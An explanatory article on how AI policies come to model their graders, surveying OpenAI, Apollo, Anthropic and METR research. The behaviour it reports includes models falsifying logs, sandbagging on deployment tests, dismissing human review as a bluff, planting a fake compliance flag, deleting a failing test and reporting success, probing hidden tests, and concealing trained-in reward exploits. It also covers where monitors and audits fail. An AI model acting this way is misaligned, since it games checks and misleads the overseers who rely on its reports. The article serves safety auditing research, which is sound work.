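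In the log scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain why the model mentioned graders more often there. According to a footnote in OpenAI's version of the study, the model also did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked directly. Training apparently made the model use its knowledge of what tests look like more often, without adding much to that knowledge. This increased use is better evidence of an emergent judge model than the knowledge alone.

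Another comparison uses two versions of a question-and-answer scenario, both of which tell the model that it is being evaluated. In the original version, a score above a certain threshold will block the model's deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In the alternative version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly during training only in the original version. This difference shows that the model was not just reacting to the word "evaluation", which appears in both.

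### A private vocabulary

Early in training, the model rarely used terms for overseers such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they were more likely to refer to something outside the scenario. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI" across the five scenarios.

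Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after extensive reading. An auditor who searched the reasoning for "grader" or "reward" would have missed some of the metagaming, and the number of missed cases could change during training as the vocabulary changed. The shift in meaning also makes it harder to say which overseer the model's terms refer to. One chain of thought about how the log scenario might be scored mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

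These chains of thought are the most direct evidence so far of beliefs about a judge, because in several unrelated tasks the model considers what might be checked, how, and with what consequences. They do not show that these beliefs determine its actions. In a scenario where the model has to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, reasoning about oversight and reward increased, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level. In other scenarios that rate rose or stayed high. The researchers could not read the reasons for these actions directly from the chain of thought. However, an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues found that the finished o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved.

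### Changing what the prompt says about reward

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up using versions of o3, tests more directly whether information about reward changes the model's behavior. The prompt contains an instruction and a hint that a different answer, in this case an odd number, will earn reward. The version from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than either an earlier version or the finished o3. The instruction's wording strongly affected how often the models followed the hint, but the difference between versions remained across rewordings.

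The model increasingly pursued the odd number when the label was "score" or "grade", but not when the label described something undesirable, such as "cost" or "loss". It was therefore responding to what the label meant, not simply following any obvious hint. The late version sometimes used the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that the developers did not want it.

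When the model was given information about oversight, higher audit rates made it somewhat less likely to follow the hint, but it still sometimes did so when an audit was almost certain. It also sometimes followed the hint after a warning that a person would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some chains of thought, the model concluded that the warning was a bluff, because there would be too much data for anyone to read.

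That last inference is about how much work people are willing to do, so the policy is using a small model of humans. But most of the experiment concerns a reward field in a prompt, and knowing that odd numbers earn reward would not help anyone predict how a person judges an essay. The result is therefore strong evidence that the policy uses information about its grader, but weak evidence that it uses a model of human judgment.

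### What later training changed

After capabilities training, OpenAI trained o3 further before release, including safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare o3 at the end of capabilities training with the released model and find that the changes differ greatly across three scenarios.

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
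| An impossible coding task, in which the model may falsely claim success | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| A log that shows values over a limit, which the model may falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The coding result shows that metagaming can survive training intended to produce good behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest a possible explanation, which is that a model can get through such training by predicting what a new environment rewards instead of considering what would help the user. When a wrong prediction earns a low reward, training may correct the prediction more easily than it changes the motive of seeking reward. They had no way to observe that motive.

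In the log scenario, metagaming and misaligned actions nearly disappeared. The released model may have learned to be honest without considering the grader, or it may still believe that falsified logs get a low reward but have stopped writing that belief down. The monitor reads only the written reasoning, so it would report the same fall in either case. A model can do some reasoning internally, especially once a conclusion has become routine enough not to need several written steps. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are working on ways to distinguish the two possibilities.

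On the deployment questions, by contrast, both metagaming and misaligned actions increased. Some of the released model's misbehavior appears to come from concern about restrictions on its capabilities or deployment. But metagaming and misbehavior do not always increase or decrease together, so measuring one is not a reliable substitute for measuring the other.

The rates in ordinary use were far lower. After manual review, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of recent internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two figures are not comparable because the samples involved different models and units. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. The true rates may be higher, since the monitor may not have flagged every case and the models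 may not have written down all their reasoning. The tests present the model with unusual conflicts and consequences, so their high rates are consistent with low rates in ordinary use.

### Whether metagaming is more than good reading

A critic of the study might object that any capable predictor has to consider where its input comes from. A language model has only the prompt, without a shared rulebook like a tabletop game's to separate the scenario from everything outside it. Two people may write the same coding task, one expecting the model to think about how they will assess the code and the other regarding such thoughts as suspicious. To tell which of them wrote the prompt, the model has to reason about the prompt's author, who is also outside the scenario.

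For example, the prompt in one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's transcripts asks whether a test question is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". A model can hardly answer this without thinking about who wrote the question and why. On this view, a high rate of metagaming may show only that the model is reading carefully and that the researchers did not make their intentions clear.

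Many examples, however, go well beyond interpreting an unclear request. In one, the prompt tells the model not to use code for intermediate calculations, and the model considers whether anyone could detect a violation before deciding to obey. It understands the instruction, so it considers monitoring only to determine whether it could disobey without being caught. The two versions of the deployment scenario also show that the reasoning depends on incentives, and in the toy environment the model chooses a reward hint over a clear instruction.

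The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating the overall rate of metagaming as a measure of misalignment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is not harmful in itself and describe it as a broad category of useful reasoning. They found no villainous persona in the chains of thought, and successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments. But the objection does little to weaken the claim that the policy models its judge. If every capable predictor reasons about the source of its input, policies will generally have models of their judges, and the important question is how they use them.

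The motive behind the reasoning also matters. Some researchers find the results less worrying if the model's only goal is to score well on the current task. A model with a longer-term goal might also seek reward, but in order to get through training unchanged. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that following such an obvious hint suggests the less worrying motive, because a model with something to hide would avoid giving itself away. Another replies that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from this behavior, and that it might also expect, correctly, that developers would not retrain it extensively over a toy example. The study's researchers say they cannot yet tell which kind of motive the model has.

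More recent evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the agents looked for new information about a grader as well as acting on what they already believed about it, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit. But this is evidence about how they treated a scoring system, and it does not show that they had learned how people judge.

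## Auditing a judge model inside a policy

An emergent judge model is part of the policy's own weights, not a separate file like a reward model, and the policy can use it without mentioning graders in its chain of thought. Auditors have tried two methods to deal with this. They change what the policy believes about its judge and measure how its behavior changes, or they read the policy's internal state while it works.

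### Changing beliefs through training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure reward-seeking, which is behavior that changes with what the policy believes its grader rewards. The odd-number experiments with o3 also measured it, by putting a hint about reward in the prompt. But a capable model may not believe the hint, or may recognize it as a test. The team's full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives examples. When a prompt described a grader and users who preferred different coding styles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. Another model gave the answer a helpful model would give, but it reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

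The researchers therefore train the belief into the model's weights. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, memos, textbooks and academic papers from an invented world in which some claim is true. The audited model then trains on these documents by predicting the next word, as in pretraining. Each claim gets about 4,600 documents. They describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI system acting on it, because the audited model might otherwise simply imitate that system.

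The claims concern harmless matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. If the model reads in the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials on models they had trained to please a known party. One, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favors comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. The models shifted about as much whichever party the documents described, so the shift did not reveal whom a model was trying to please.

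The solution is to finetune two copies of the model on opposite conflicts. One copy learns that the grader wants feature f and users want the reverse, and the other copy learns that users want f and the grader wants the reverse. Then

grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want the reverse) − R(grader wants the reverse, users want f),

where R is the share of the copy's programs that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users has a negative gap. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because a model that ignores the documents would have one, and so would a model that gives both parties equal weight. The gap measures the grader's influence relative to someone else's.

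Percentage points are a poor unit when a model already does something nearly always or nearly never. The paper therefore uses log odds for averages over many tasks, so that a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 90% to 96%.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capabilities training, before any safety training. The documents described the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations, which should matter little to a programmer. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of parties with three style features in both directions.

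The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to whatever the documents described. But of the four sets of tasks the team used throughout the study, two showed a pronounced rise and two gave mixed results.

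A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to finish a programming task that required a restricted tool, and it could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
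|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log odds. Of the four copies, the late one that believed the grader rewards honesty kept its promise most often, so a developer who tested only that copy would have thought the later training had improved the model. The same pattern appeared in the scenario where the model can falsify a log. The late version's honesty depended on its belief about the grader, and ordinary testing would not have revealed this dependence as long as the belief stayed the same.

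### Whether the gap measures the right thing

Nobody knows in advance whom o3 is trying to please, so the researchers also tested the method on models whose target they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favored the right party. For example, the grader-pleasing copy favored the grader over users by 81 points. On the other three sets of tasks, the method failed for the user-pleasing copy, which on average sided slightly with the grader against users. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this copy had learned its disposition least well. This may explain the failure, but an auditor who did not know how the copy had been trained would have named the wrong party.

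A better check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the unmodified version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. Redwood's independent impression was that gpt-oss-120b had become more strongly reward-seeking. The documents never mention editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader. Højmark and colleagues note that this did not have to happen, since a model can cheat from a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering reward.

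The method has several weaknesses, many of which the paper acknowledges:

- The researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. If a new model shows no gap, the recipe may have failed. Models that could recall the invented facts when asked often did not bring them up during more complex tasks.
- Finetuning produces a different model from the one under audit. On the honesty task, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break its promise much less often than before, probably because they made it think more about honesty in general. The documents had therefore changed more than one belief.
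- Some of the claims are odd. A model may give less weight to its developer's leadership when the leadership supposedly has a strict policy on quotation marks. This could inflate the gap at any one point in training, but it would not explain why the gap grew. For that, the later versions would also have to find the grader's documents relatively more convincing, and the paper concludes that neither this nor the other alternatives it examined account for the rise.
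- The trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions of o3 that the public never used.
- More capable models may notice that the documents are false and hide their reaction.

Even with a better recipe, the method could not reveal what a policy already believes about its grader, because the auditor supplies the belief. It measures only how much the policy relies on such beliefs. In the light bulb example, it could show that a policy would change its answer if it thought raters used calculators, but not whether the policy thinks they do.

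### Probes for what a model believes about a user

An auditor can find out what a policy already represents by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. Like a reward model's last layer, it computes a weighted sum of activations, but its training labels record a fact, such as whether the user is a student.

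In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used such probes in TalkTuner, a dashboard that showed people a chatbot's internal estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. People could change an estimate and see how the chatbot's answers changed. An auditor could do the same with a policy's estimate of how carefully a rater checks arithmetic, which would help to distinguish a belief about the judge from a habit.

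To build a probe, the auditor has to know what to look for and have labeled examples of it. A probe for hurried raters might learn to detect sentence fragments if the hurried raters in its training data all wrote that way. Even a carefully built probe can be unreliable. Anthropic made one to detect when Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, believed it was being tested. To build it, Anthropic compared the model's activations on prompts that described a situation as a test and on prompts that described the same situation without saying so. Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy, and it agreed only weakly with another method of detecting the same belief.

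### Turning activations into text

That other method was an early use of the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activations from those paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, which trains it to put as much of the information as possible into the text.

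The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives activations, so the researchers first trained both halves on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the texts that produced the activations. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

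The reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. The verbalizer is itself a policy, with the reconstructor as its judge, and the two could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in the explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

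The researchers tried the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 with a variant of the odd-number task. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 answered 42 and never mentioned the reward. The explanations of its activations mentioned both the reward for even numbers and the possibility that the exchange was an alignment test.

To see whether this belief affected the answer, the researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers earned a penalty. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations at one token of the prompt. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit changed only the description of the reward and did not ask for odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the model had a belief about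 the reward and used it to choose its answer. However, small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus 4.6 picks an even number, and the experiment does not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

### False statements in the explanations

Natural language autoencoders often produce explanations that contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the name of a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Further training did not reduce the share of false claims.

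An auditor can catch a verbalizer's false claim about a text by reading the text, but has nothing to check against when the verbalizer says that the model expects a grader to check only the last line. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may infer what a model in that situation would probably be thinking instead of reporting what the activations contain.

The researchers could not observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so they changed circumstances that should make that belief stronger or weaker. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of those tokens did. The count was higher for tests than for ordinary use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a "this is a test" direction and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote test questions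 to sound like real requests. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was in a test.

These percentages can be used to compare conditions, but they do not measure how strongly the model believes anything. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If an explanation wrongly mentions a test one time in a thousand, and errors at different tokens are independent, 5% of innocent transcripts will have at least one such error among 50 tokens. With an error rate of one in a hundred, 39% will. The actual rate looks low, since the count flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

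The tool can also miss a belief that the model states openly. In a test where the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than the model's own words did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the explanations for tokens next to the model's remark about being tested did not mention it.

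### Grader awareness in Anthropic's system cards

A policy can think it is in a test without having any view of what the test rewards. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, has two examples from training that come closer to a model of the judge.

In one case, the model had instructions not to use macros. It used them anyway and put a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True", at the top of its script, where it had no effect. The model's text did not mention grading, but explanations of its activations described the variable as a signal to "potential checkers" and included speculation about which restrictions the grader would check. In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without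 mentioning the deletion. Explanations at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some described a worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

If these explanations are accurate, they show what the policy expects its grader to check. They would then describe the content of a judge model, which the grader gap cannot do. But a person who saw only the unused variable's name would probably also guess that someone was trying to fool a checker, and the verbalizer may have made the same guess. In the second example, the prompt said that most of the model's reward would come from fixing the failing tests. Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and found none, which it attributes to the limits of those autoencoders. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected the model's behavior in either case.

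Anthropic's later cards also report how common such awareness is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other percentages because each one counts something different.

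| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code transcripts with any sign of test awareness in 50 sampled tokens | 4% |
| Mythos Preview | Turns in simulated safety audits with test awareness, written or unwritten | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Turns in internal Claude Code use with unwritten test awareness | about 0.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Training episodes with unwritten grader awareness | about 5% |

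The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness that the single percentages combine. Nominal awareness is a passive belief that someone will grade the work, and exploitative awareness means that the model acts to satisfy the grader it assumes exists. Most of the awareness Anthropic found was nominal. Both kinds were considerably more common in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, and probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that the verbalizer had flagged there. Sparse autoencoders again found nothing. Unwritten reasoning about graders also became more common as training went on, which fits the trend in o3's grader gap, although the two results come from different companies, models and tools. When Anthropic then suppressed these representations, the model's behavior changed.

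Nominal awareness, like metagaming, is not harmful in itself. Exploitative awareness is a stronger sign of an emergent judge model, because the policy uses the information. It is also harder to establish, since the auditor has to know why the policy acted as it did.

In all of these cases, the developer took the measurements. Anthropic trained the model, built the verbalizer as a copy of it, and chose which transcripts to examine. Other language models then graded the explanations. In the autoencoder study, these included Claude models, which may share the audited model's blind spots. The o3 study was a collaboration with Apollo Research, but OpenAI staff did most of the training. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without the weights and training transcripts, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and autoencoders for several open models. External evaluators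 mostly have to work from behavior. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR found that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests, which is clearly an action aimed at a grader regardless of what the activations contain.

### A hidden objective for auditors to find

Auditing methods are easiest to evaluate when someone other than the auditor knows the right answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a false theory of its judge and asked other teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

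The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models. According to the paper, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate and score responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit biases that it had seen only in the documents. A habit of adding chocolate to recipes would not have spread to other biases, so the model was using a belief about what its judge rewards.

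Three of the four teams found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The training data was especially important because it contained the documents about the biases, and a team that searched it for the right words could find the whole theory written out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model organism to test whether an auditor could succeed without the data. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original experiment. They trained the autoencoder on general text that excluded the Oxford documents. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read the activations at the point where the model's answer began. The explanations of those activations mentioned known biases of reward models. Agents using sparse autoencoders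 could find a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the chocolate with the model's other quirks.

Autoencoders trained on a later layer turned up references to individual biases but never to reward models, so an auditor who used that layer would have missed the explanation. Agents that could search only the pretraining data usually found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further help. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked there.

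This is also an easy version of the problem. The model had learned its theory of the judge from documents that stated it in plain English, which gave the verbalizer words to describe it. A policy that learns about its judge only from scores might never link what it learns to such words. The agents were also told that the model was misaligned and asked to find the cause, so the experiment measured how often they found a real objective but not their false-positive rate on normal models. Because the biases are fictional, the audit recovered a model of a judge, not of humans.

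### When an audit finds nothing

Suppose an auditor thinks a policy is equally likely to have or lack a judge model, and uses a method that would find one 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability of a judge model falls from 50% to 17%. If a second, independent method that is just as good also finds nothing, it falls to about 4%.

In practice, nobody knows whether the detection rate is 80%, because rates have only been measured in models where researchers planted something to find. A judge model that arises by itself may be harder to detect. The methods are also not fully independent. Probes and sparse autoencoders both look for information that a weighted sum can pick out, so they could both miss the same thing. Verbalizers do not have that limit, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information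 into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

A clean result also applies only to the tasks the auditor tried. A policy might ignore graders when it writes short Python programs but still adjust its answers to what it predicts an anxious user wants to hear. Most measurements so far concern code, tests and automated graders, where researchers expected reward-seeking to be strongest. No comparable audit has examined how a deployed chatbot models the people who rate it.

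Pretraining alone gives a language model some information about judges, so no audit could show that a policy has none. An audit can support the narrower claim that, on certain tasks, changing a policy's beliefs about its judge did not noticeably change the policy's behavior.

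## Removing a judge model from a policy

Language models learn about judges from ordinary text before anyone trains them on verdicts, so a developer who wants a policy without a judge model has to deal with both that knowledge and anything later training adds. The developer could keep the information out of the training data, try to erase it from the finished model, or leave it in place and change the reward so that the policy gains nothing by using it. The last option may do more to change the policy's behavior, though it is not removal in the strict sense, which requires the information to be permanently gone.

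### Hiding facts about people

In 2021, Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people from an AI system could prevent it from learning the instrumental policy, which answers questions by predicting what people would say. A system that knew too little about people to predict their answers might learn to answer honestly instead. He decided that this was probably not a good approach.

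One problem is that even if a system never reads any psychology, it will come across things people have made, such as road maps and programming languages, that reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A policy that predicts people can use this information, but an honest policy may have no use for it, so training could still favor a policy between the two.

The training answers also leak information about people. Suppose the answer is always that the diamond is on its pedestal when the camera shows a diamond there. The system can then infer that people rely on the camera, even if it has no other information about them.

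Christiano also distrusts plans that depend on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from an increasingly capable system. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a code works, and rely on a secret key or on the attacker's limited computing power. The closest equivalent he suggests is including other machine-learning systems in the training process, so that the process becomes harder to predict as those systems improve. He concedes that hiding information defeats his specific arguments for expecting the instrumental policy, and says he might reconsider this approach if others failed.

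The leak through training is especially serious for judge models, because every verdict is information about a judge. In the earlier example, hurried raters approve the polished wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 40% of the time. With only ten verdicts on each answer, that gap is twice its standard error. Reinforcement learning uses data less efficiently than a statistician would, but it gets many thousands of verdicts. Even if a developer had removed every fact about hurried readers from the pretraining text, training would soon teach the policy the most useful one, which is that they approve the polished wrong answer more often than the correct one.

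### Filtering the pretraining text

The best evidence about withholding information from a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Other versions used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

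The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining.

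However, the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This seriously limits filtering as a way to remove a judge model, because a policy often learns about its judge from the prompt, either from the way a user writes or from a description of how someone will grade the work.

Knowledge of people is also much harder to isolate than knowledge of dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. Other teams have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering might remove facts about one particular grader. Had Marks and colleagues left out the documents about an invented Oxford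 paper, their model would presumably never have learned its false theory of reward models. But novels, product reviews, forum arguments and manuals that print warnings in bold all imply that hurried readers miss errors, and filtering out all such text would leave very little to train on.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, which might have replaced the models' correct beliefs with wrong ones. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better, without giving them a coherent false picture. A developer who tried to mislead a policy about its raters could have the same problem.

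### Erasing a concept from activations

A developer who cannot withhold a concept can try to delete it from the policy's activations. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact method for doing so. Let X be the activations and let Z be 1 if the rater is hurried and 0 if the rater is careful. The method makes the smallest change to X that reduces its covariance with Z to zero. If the developer knows Z for every example, the edited activations are

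X′ = X − Σ_XZ·Σ_ZZ⁺·(Z − E[Z]).

Here Σ_XZ is the covariance between the activations and the label. Because there is only one label, Σ_ZZ⁺ is 1 divided by the label's variance. Suppose half the raters are hurried, and one activation averages 3 for hurried raters and 1 for careful ones. The covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the formula subtracts 2(Z − 0.5). This lowers the activation by 1 for hurried raters and raises it by 1 for careful ones, so both averages become 2.

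A deployed policy does not come with labels for its raters. The standard version of the method therefore learns from labeled examples which directions in the activations carry the concept, and then removes those directions from every new input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2)·P·Σ^(+1/2)·(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance of the activations with one another. Reading from the right, the formula centers the activations, rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, uses P to pick out the part that carries the concept, and converts that part back to the original scale before subtracting it.

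After this edit, a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than a constant prediction, but a nonlinear predictor may still succeed. Suppose the activation is always 2 for careful raters, and for hurried raters it is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. Both averages are 2, so the covariance between activation and rater type is zero and the method has nothing to remove. Yet a predictor that checks whether the activation equals 2 can identify every rater's type. A language model is a nonlinear network, so its later layers could do the same. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also tests erasure with nonlinear predictors. A policy might also infer the rater type again from the user's sentence fragments, which are still in the prompt.

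One could instead train the policy against an adversary, a second network trained to extract facts about people from the policy's activations. The adversary must not already contain those facts, or its success wouldn't show that the policy contains them. This is easy to ensure for a random number that changes with every run, but facts about people stay the same, so the adversary could learn them during its own training. Training the adversary only briefly would help, but the policy might then store the facts in a form that only a stronger adversary could extract.

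Even perfect erasure could make the policy less useful. A user in a hurry may want a short answer, and a policy that cannot represent hurry cannot adjust for it.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods change the model's weights instead of its activations. One method trains the model to make correct answers less likely, another disrupts its internal processing of the unwanted topic, and a third trains it on incorrect facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether the information was gone. They retrained models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked about others that nobody could infer from the first set. If the model improved on these other facts, the information must still have been in its weights.

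Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, for every unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities largely intact. A model that answered 80% of the questions correctly before unlearning would answer at least 70% correctly after retraining.

Later results suggest that such knowledge can return even without an attacker who has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to redirect its activations when it processes harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled this safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge in models trained on filtered text. Developers often train policies further for unrelated reasons, so an "unlearned" judge model could come back by accident. If that training uses verdicts, it would also teach the policy about its judges directly.

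A good test of removal would compare how quickly the edited model relearns the information with how quickly a model that never had it learns it. O'Brien and colleagues were able to build the second model by filtering the training data. Nobody has a comparable model for general knowledge of people, so a successful removal would be hard to prove. The test is more practical for facts that a policy learned only from verdicts, such as one judge's bias toward long critiques, because a copy saved before that training can serve as the comparison.

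### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Developers can also interfere with a representation while the model runs. Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to see how much the model's good behavior depended on recognizing tests. The company recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one in which an agent recognized that it was in a test and one in which it did not, and subtracted one set from the other to get a vector for test awareness. It made similar vectors for whether anyone was monitoring the outputs and for whether an agent behaved differently when observed.

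It then pushed the activations away from each vector during simulated safety audits. It repeated this with control vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving, because any push might disturb the model.

With each of the three awareness vectors, the model less often mentioned being tested and misbehaved moderately more. Most clearly, it cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it, and it also followed harmful system prompts somewhat more often. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

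The model may have behaved better because it thought someone was testing it. But a request that looks like a safety test usually also looks dangerous, so the push may instead have made the model less suspicious in general. The experiment cannot easily distinguish these explanations. It also covered only awareness of being tested, which is one part of a judge model.

This was suppression rather than removal, because steering of this kind subtracts the same vector from every activation. In the rater example, subtracting 1 from every activation lowers the averages from 3 and 1 to 2 and 0. The gap is still 2, so a probe could still tell the raters apart. Steering changes how later layers respond but leaves the weights unchanged, so the original behavior returns when the steering stops. Anthropic also limited the steering strength to about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, because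 stronger steering began to produce strange outputs.

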